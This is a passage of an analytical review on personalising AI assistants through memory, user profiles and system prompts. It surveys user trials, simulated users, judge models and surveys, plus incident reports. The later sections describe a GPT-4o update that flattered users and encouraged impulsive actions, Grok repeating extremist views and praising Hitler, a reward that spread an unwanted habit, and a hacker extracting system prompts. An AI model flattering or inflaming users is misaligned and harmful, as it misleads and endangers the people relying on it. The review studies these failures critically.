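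Closeness, perceived competence and usefulness rose over the five days in every group. The researchers attribute this to repeated use, which seems likely, but the study had no group that skipped the conversations, and the analysis includes only people who completed all five days. About a tenth of those who began dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

The results do not support a figure caption's suggestion that survey personalisation may increase regret and that memory makes the model seem less creepy, because neither difference was significant.

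### Instructions without any memories

After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the model's advice than the control group did. The difference was 0.34 scale points in the memory group (p = 0.003) and 0.39 in the survey group (p < 0.001). These results are exploratory, but they would remain significant after correction for around 15 tests, so chance isn't the most likely explanation.

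The researchers suggest that a model comes across as presumptuous when it seems to know something about a stranger. This could apply to the survey group, but on day one the memory group's model had no earlier conversation to summarise. It therefore had no memories, and no more information about the person than the control group's model had.

It did have the added principles on personalisation, which told the model that it was a personalised assistant, that it knew a great deal about the user, and that "very few of your responses should be generic". *Tailored to you* acknowledges in a footnote that these instructions may explain the difference. A model that follows them without any data might invent familiarity or give oddly specific advice. The printed prompts also differ in a way unrelated to personalisation. Only the personalised one tells the model to match the user's emotional intensity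 and avoid catastrophic language, although the researchers report adding such guidance for every group after a pilot. If the control group's prompt really lacked this guidance, the control model may have given more dramatic and more persuasive advice.

The memory group had no memories yet on day one, so its result that day happens to show the effect of the instructions alone. The survey group had the same general instructions plus a full profile, and its result differed by only 0.05 points, so the profile seems to have contributed very little to the drop. On later days the memory group had both instructions and memories, so their effects can't be separated.

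The survey group's willingness to take advice rose slightly faster than the control group's, by 0.05 points a day (p = 0.046). At that rate, the gap would have roughly halved by the fifth day. The memory group did not clearly catch up. It's unclear whether catching up is good for users, since the trial measured how willing people were to take the advice, not whether it was sound.

### Personalised research reports

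Relationship advice has no agreed right answer. Researchers who ask for a summary of the literature can judge more easily whether a personalised answer meets their needs. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a tool called MyScholarQA for this purpose. It works in three steps:

1. The user picks some papers, and a model infers a profile covering the user's knowledge, research style, writing style, audience and opinions.
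2. When the user asks a question, the tool proposes ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section on a particular method.
3. It writes a report that follows the proposals the user has approved, and highlights the passages that reflect them.

Users can edit or switch off any part of the profile and any proposal. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists tried the tool with their own papers and questions. They were satisfied with 73% of the items they judged, which included statements in their profiles, proposals and how the report carried out those proposals. The interviews didn't include an unpersonalised tool for comparison, so this figure doesn't show that personalisation helped. In a preliminary study, all five participants preferred the personalised report to a generic one, but they liked the personalised and generic proposals about equally often.

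The complaints are more instructive. The percentages below are shares of the unsatisfactory items of each kind.

| Part of the tool | Common errors |
|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong technical terms for the user's field (27.6%); claims that fit only some of the user's papers (17.9%); habits that everyone in the field shares (12.8%); false contrasts, such as "You are X, not Y" (12.2%) |
| Proposals | Too narrow (43.8%); too far from the question (23.6%) |
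| Report | Too vague (38.0%); wrong format (25.3%); ignored part of an approved proposal (22.8%) |

Several of these errors could occur in any user profile. Generalising from a single paper is the same mistake as inferring that a user dislikes risotto because they abandoned one once. The overly narrow proposals show that a profile can also restrict an answer to what the user already knows when they wanted something new.

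A profile can also be offensive. While checking profiles for a test dataset, Balepur and colleagues found one that described the author as possibly not a native English speaker, based on awkward phrasing. Their tool would have shown the user this description and let them delete it, whereas a product that hides its profiles would have used it without the user seeing it.

### Why simulated users predict groups better than individuals

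Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most research on personalisation doesn't include them. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 conference included studies with real end users. Many of the others used simulated users or judge models.

Kirk and colleagues tested this shortcut by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. They gave it the person's demographic data and what the person had written about their values and preferences. In one version, they also gave it the person's four conversations and had it rank the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

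Both versions came close to the overall result. The estimated popularity of the four models had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the human estimates, although one version swapped the two fine-tuned models. A high correlation across only four models is not very demanding, however. For individuals, Kirk and colleagues counted how often the simulated user picked the person's favourite, and measured agreement between whole rankings with

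τ = (C − D) / 6

where C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Four models make six pairs. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random ranking gives 0 on average. The human benchmark compares each person's ranking with the ranking implied by that person's own ratings. The fourth row is a calculation from the published estimates and shows what would happen if every participant received the same prediction, namely the average human ranking.

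| Prediction of a person's ranking | Favourite correct | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Simulated user who read the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The average ranking for everyone | About 31% | About 0.18 |
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |

The simulated user that held its own conversations did no better overall than a prediction that ignores the individual. It picked the favourite about as often and got the whole ranking wrong more often. The version that read the real conversations did a little better, but it had the advantage of seeing how each person talked to the models.

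The simulated users ranked the models in the right overall order because they shared people's general tastes. Like real participants, they tended to prefer longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, which the fine-tuned models gave more often. Their errors also largely cancelled out in the averages. For example, the version with its own conversations ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the model in the last position best in only 7.2%. Software shuffled the order, so this bias favoured each model equally often and hardly affected the overall ranking. But it made many individual predictions wrong, because a person's favourite was often in the last position.

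The simulated conversations also differed from real ones. People wrote short, informal messages and brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users wrote polished paragraphs about work–life balance and universal basic income, and often repeated phrases from their profiles. On the judge model's scale from 1 to 10, the simulated users averaged 3.4 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for people.

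Simulated users change how the tested model behaves. In real conversations, a more sycophantic message from either side predicted a more sycophantic reply from the other. With simulated users, the model became slightly less sycophantic after a flattering message. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that escalates between the assistant and real users. GPT-4o with a short description is a basic simulator by current standards, and newer simulators trained on human behaviour may do better.

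Judge models have similar trouble with personalised answers. Balepur and colleagues asked four of them to predict whether a user had liked an output. Users had liked two thirds of the outputs, so always predicting "liked" would be right two thirds of the time, and none of the judges beat that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge model agreed with users' clear preferences in 59.6% of cases. It chose the answer with memories far more often than the users did, so it would make a company's memory feature look better than it is.

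A judge trained on people's actual choices reached 72.8%. That is probably close to the limit, since the people who repeated their judgements after three days kept their strong preferences only 73.9% of the time.

### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

At the end of their experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six sources of information that an AI could use to personalise its answers. Participants rated each source for usefulness, how much control it left them and how comfortable they would feel. The table gives the average of the three ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

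| Source | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic data | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological traits | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | Passive | 36 |

Active methods, in which people deliberately tell the system what they want, averaged 74, while passive methods, which use information the user did not provide as an instruction, averaged 53. Chat history, which memory features draw on, scored 71 for usefulness, about six points below written instructions, but 58 for control, about 15 points below them.

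Participants reported these attitudes after an hour-long study, and people often accept in practice what they say they dislike in a survey. The attitudes also don't measure how well each method works. Participants found custom instructions the most acceptable method, but no condition in the experiment used only the participant's own words. The trials therefore don't test the prediction that preferences people write themselves help more than those software infers.

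## What deployed assistants and their users show

The people in these trials talked to models that researchers had set up. Commercial assistants usually have longer base prompts, and their personalised prompts can combine text from several sources. Companies seldom publish controlled experiments on these products, so the evidence comes mainly from help pages, published or extracted prompts, companies' explanations of faults, and surveys.

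### Standing instructions and memory in ChatGPT and Claude

The limits and defaults in this table come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* and *Memory in ChatGPT*, and from Anthropic's *Set organization instructions* and *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| Feature | Who writes the text | Limit or default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT custom instructions | The user | 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans, 5,000 on the others |
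| ChatGPT memory | Mostly software | No separate storage limit for past chats |
| Claude organisation instructions | The owner of a company's account | 3,000 characters |
| Claude memory | Mostly the model | On for Free, Pro and Max plans, off for Team and Enterprise |

ChatGPT's memory is also on by default, according to Popular Science. It can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for this material only when it is likely to improve the answer, so the personalised prompt can differ from one message to the next.

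OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of notes, which it mostly wrote when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that gathers information from many conversations. The current version, which Thurrott (2026) dates to 4 June, also revises old entries. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over.

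OpenAI evaluates memory on whether the model recalls facts, follows preferences and stays up to date, and reports improvement. These are sensible goals, but the evaluation doesn't measure whether a growing memory weakens the base prompt or whether people like the result. In one of OpenAI's examples, a personalised itinerary for Singapore gives low priority to the city's food markets because the user dislikes cramped seating. That may suit this user, or it may be the kind of narrowness that scientists complained about when they tested MyScholarQA.

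Users can't see everything that ChatGPT uses to personalise an answer. The memory summary may omit details, and the list of sources below an answer may be incomplete. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete it. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up and any other copies. The argument that people can read and correct a written profile therefore applies only partly to ChatGPT's memory.

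The change from a list to a summary also matters to people who chose the exact wording of their notes. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change disruptive. This is a single complaint, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. Custom instructions still keep the user's wording, but they have a character limit.

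Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes standing instructions for all of a user's conversations, standing instructions for a single project, and styles that control tone and format. Claude's memory consists of separate topics that the user can read, edit or delete. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it.

By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive information, such as details about health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude remembers for meal planning only if the user has turned on sensitive topics. This protects privacy, but the allergy may be the fact that matters most in a recipe. The user's written instructions are a safer place for it because they apply to every conversation.

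In companies, Claude can receive instructions from both an employer and an employee. If the employer requires formal English and the employee asks for a casual tone, Claude should follow the employer and answer formally. But Anthropic warns that this priority "relies on prompt-level instructions" and that behaviour may vary in rare cases when the two directly contradict each other, so it advises employers to test their instructions. The employee also can't read the employer's instructions, and may not know why Claude stays formal.

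### What published base prompts contain

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts for *Who Controls the Conversation?* in July 2025. Nine that Anthropic had published averaged 11,714 characters, and four from xAI averaged 3,212. Another 1,107 prompts, for single-purpose assistants such as one that teaches German to beginners, averaged 2,841. A paying ChatGPT user can write more text than many of these assistants have in their entire prompt.

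The researchers sorted the contents of the prompts into seven topics: the assistant's role, its capabilities, communication style, safety and law, technical operation, values, and answer quality. All seven appeared in prompts for both general and single-purpose assistants. The role took up more of the text in single-purpose prompts, while general ones more often covered technical operation. The collection isn't representative, since many companies keep their prompts secret and enthusiasts extracted some of the others.

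Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about system prompts, gives examples of how varied their instructions are. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 states that export controls led Anthropic to suspend two other models in June 2026, which Opus 5 couldn't have learned from its training. An earlier Claude prompt allows the model to insist on kindness when a user is rude.

Users can override some instructions in a system prompt but not others. A prompt that someone extracted from GPT-5 sets the level of detail at 3 out of 10, as a default that any user or developer can change. The prompt for OpenAI's study mode has strict rules against doing the user's homework, even though it also tells the model to find out the user's goals and school year. This resembles the division between defaults and fixed rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. However, a few examples can't show how often base prompts mention user preferences.

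Extracted prompts may contain errors because a model can invent text when asked for its instructions. Willison couldn't confirm the GPT-5 prompt, but GPT-5 separately described its level of detail as "about 3/10". For study mode, several different requests produced the same text, which would be unlikely if the model had invented it.

### Two faults in Grok's instructions

Grok answers publicly on the social network X, so users quickly notice problems with its answers. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such answer to a question about a baseball player's salary.

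xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reprints, was that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

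xAI's explanation of the immediate cause is plausible, because an instruction to discuss a topic would naturally produce answers about it. But xAI didn't publish the wording or say who had made the change or how many users or replies it affected. Grok generated text blaming a "rogue employee", but a model's answer is poor evidence of what happened inside the company. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

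After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, review every change and monitor the answers around the clock. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other software added a set of old instructions to the prompt on the night of 7 July, and they stayed there for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot. Neumann and colleagues describe the July changes as "unauthorized", but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident.

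xAI says that it removed and varied parts of the prompt to find out which lines were responsible, and it blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok repeat and reinforce extremist views that users had already expressed.

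The line about tone is a base instruction to adapt to the user, like the one Jain and colleagues suspect of increasing sycophancy. The Grok incident is consistent with their suspicion, but xAI published no counts from its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

The prompt doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Willison reports that the programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the prompt doesn't push other companies' models into racism. Even if the old instructions triggered the behaviour, Grok's training may have made it unusually easy to trigger. Giving the same instructions and posts to several other models would test this.

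The incident also casts doubt on whether published prompts match what users get. Willison first suspected a line in xAI's public files that welcomed politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed a different line, which had never appeared in those files. The company had updated the files by hand, and they didn't include text that other software added later.

A related fault in the newer Grok 4 came from web search results. When users asked for its surname, the model found the "MechaHitler" jokes online and gave that as its name. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the base prompt not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. A new instruction is not evidence that the old prompt was at fault, because a company can use the base prompt to fix a problem that began elsewhere.

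### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. After the update, ChatGPT was noticeably more flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Not all of them used the new version, so that figure is an upper limit on how many could have encountered the problem that week.

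OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy mainly to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. But it calls this an early assessment and reports no test that removed the changes one at a time.

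As part of the remedy, OpenAI edited the base prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and it began to restore the previous model the next day. OpenAI doesn't report how well the edit worked, and the full return to the old model followed so soon that the two effects can't be separated using users' experiences.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator offered a different explanation. Fortune (2025) reports that Pliny claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce sycophancy, so the two versions would differ whether or not the first had caused the flattery. Running the updated model with each prompt could show how much the wording contributed, but Pliny compared prompts from before and after the model itself had changed.

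The role of memory is the least certain. OpenAI says that users' memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that they increased it generally. ChatGPT had begun to draw on past chats automatically that month, and the timing suggests a link. But memory alone probably wasn't enough to cause the problem, because the feature remained after OpenAI restored the old model, which it describes as more balanced. The update also included training changes meant to make better use of memory, and these could have contributed even in conversations with no stored notes.

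OpenAI found the problem by watching early use and reading users' feedback. Its pre-release tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. As in the fine-tuning trial by Kirk and colleagues, users' approval was a poor guide to whether the model had become too agreeable.

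### Goblins in Codex

In April 2026, Willison quoted an instruction from the base prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The next day, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained that the company's models had developed a habit of using such creatures in metaphors.

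The habit seems to have started with personalisation. ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt included instructions to use playful language and a passage celebrating the strangeness of the world, but none of the text that OpenAI quotes mentions goblins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which works out to nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

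OpenAI traced the increase in goblin and gremlin mentions to reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the model's answers then became training data for later models, which could have reinforced the pattern.

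OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model was never available with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. When OpenAI's employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company added the line to the base prompt.

This interference works through training, unlike the interference in the earlier experiments. Training with one personalised prompt changed the model, so it also affected people who had never chosen that personality. Other personalised text could have the same effect. OpenAI, for instance, uses information from people's custom instructions to improve its models, including to teach them to follow such instructions "without overdoing it".

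The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is fairly good, because the company compared answers to the same tasks and followed the habit through training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, which could explain some of the difference in ordinary use but not why the reward gave higher scores to answers with the habit. OpenAI doesn't report training a model without that reward to see whether the habit disappears. It also gives no figures for how many people used Codex or how well the new instruction worked. But it published a command that removes the goblin lines from the prompt, so users can compare Codex's answers with and without them.

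### Which faults become public

These incidents probably misrepresent which faults are common. A reply about South Africa to a baseball question is easy to recognise and share, but someone who gets a recipe without an allergen warning may never know the company required one. Faults in the base prompt affect many people at once, while faults in a personalised prompt may affect one person in a private conversation. The shortage of public incidents involving a single user's profile is therefore weak evidence that profiles are safe.

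Companies also investigate their own faults and choose what to publish. They have prompts, training records and usage data that outsiders lack, but they may prefer explanations that make a fault look isolated or already fixed. If a company changed the prompt, the model and other software together, even an accurate account lacks a comparison that isolates the prompt's effect. Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and suggest how it happened, but they can't show how often two-layer prompts fail.

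### What users want to see and control

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people online about system prompts. Of the participants, 44% used AI at least daily and another 47% weekly. Only 12% had neither known nor suspected that system prompts existed. The researchers explained system prompts with real examples from Anthropic and xAI, then asked about benefits, risks, openness and control. Participants could also explain their answers in their own words.

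| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should users be able to see system prompts? | Definitely 68%, depending on the situation 21%, no 11% |
| What should companies show? (most popular choices) | The complete prompt 27%, a summary 23%, specific topics 13% |
| Should users have some influence? | Yes 79%, no 13%, would rather know how the prompt is designed 8% |
| What kind of influence? (selected choices) | Setting preferences 20%, ready-made options 15%, automatic adaptation 14%, unrestricted editing 8% |

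Most participants wanted openness and influence, but they disagreed on what form these should take. One wrote that more control would make them happier. Another didn't want "to act as a developer for the AI" because they feared making the answers worse. Some wanted to see the prompt only for medical, legal or financial questions, or when the assistant had refused a harmless request.

When asked about general objections to publishing prompts, 73% of them accepted that it could create security risks and 57% that people could misuse the information. Most still wanted some openness. More than half saw no reason to hide the prompt from them personally, but they could think this and still worry about what other people might do with it.

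Participants were most comfortable with instructions about safety and law, and least comfortable with those giving the AI a role. Instructions about communication style made them especially worried about bias and losing control. This somewhat supports the usual division, in which the company sets safety rules and the user chooses the tone. But each participant answered detailed questions about only three of the seven topics, so on average fewer than 50 people judged each topic. The examples also influenced the answers. Some participants' objections to communication style instructions were about a prompt that told the assistant to protect its instructions, which has little to do with tone.

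Participants ranked reducing bias as the greatest potential benefit of a system prompt and creating bias as the greatest risk. Some trusted companies to prevent harmful answers, while others suspected them of using prompts to promote their own interests or politics.

The survey measures what people say they want after a short introduction, and they gave up nothing by asking for more openness. It doesn't show whether they would read a prompt of 11,714 characters or notice if it changed. The small sample also makes the ranking of options with similar support uncertain, since 22 people chose to set preferences and 15 chose automatic adaptation. Participants didn't use assistants with different controls, so a popular option might still produce worse answers. A company could learn more by giving some users an editable summary and others the full prompt, then checking which group corrects more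 mistakes.
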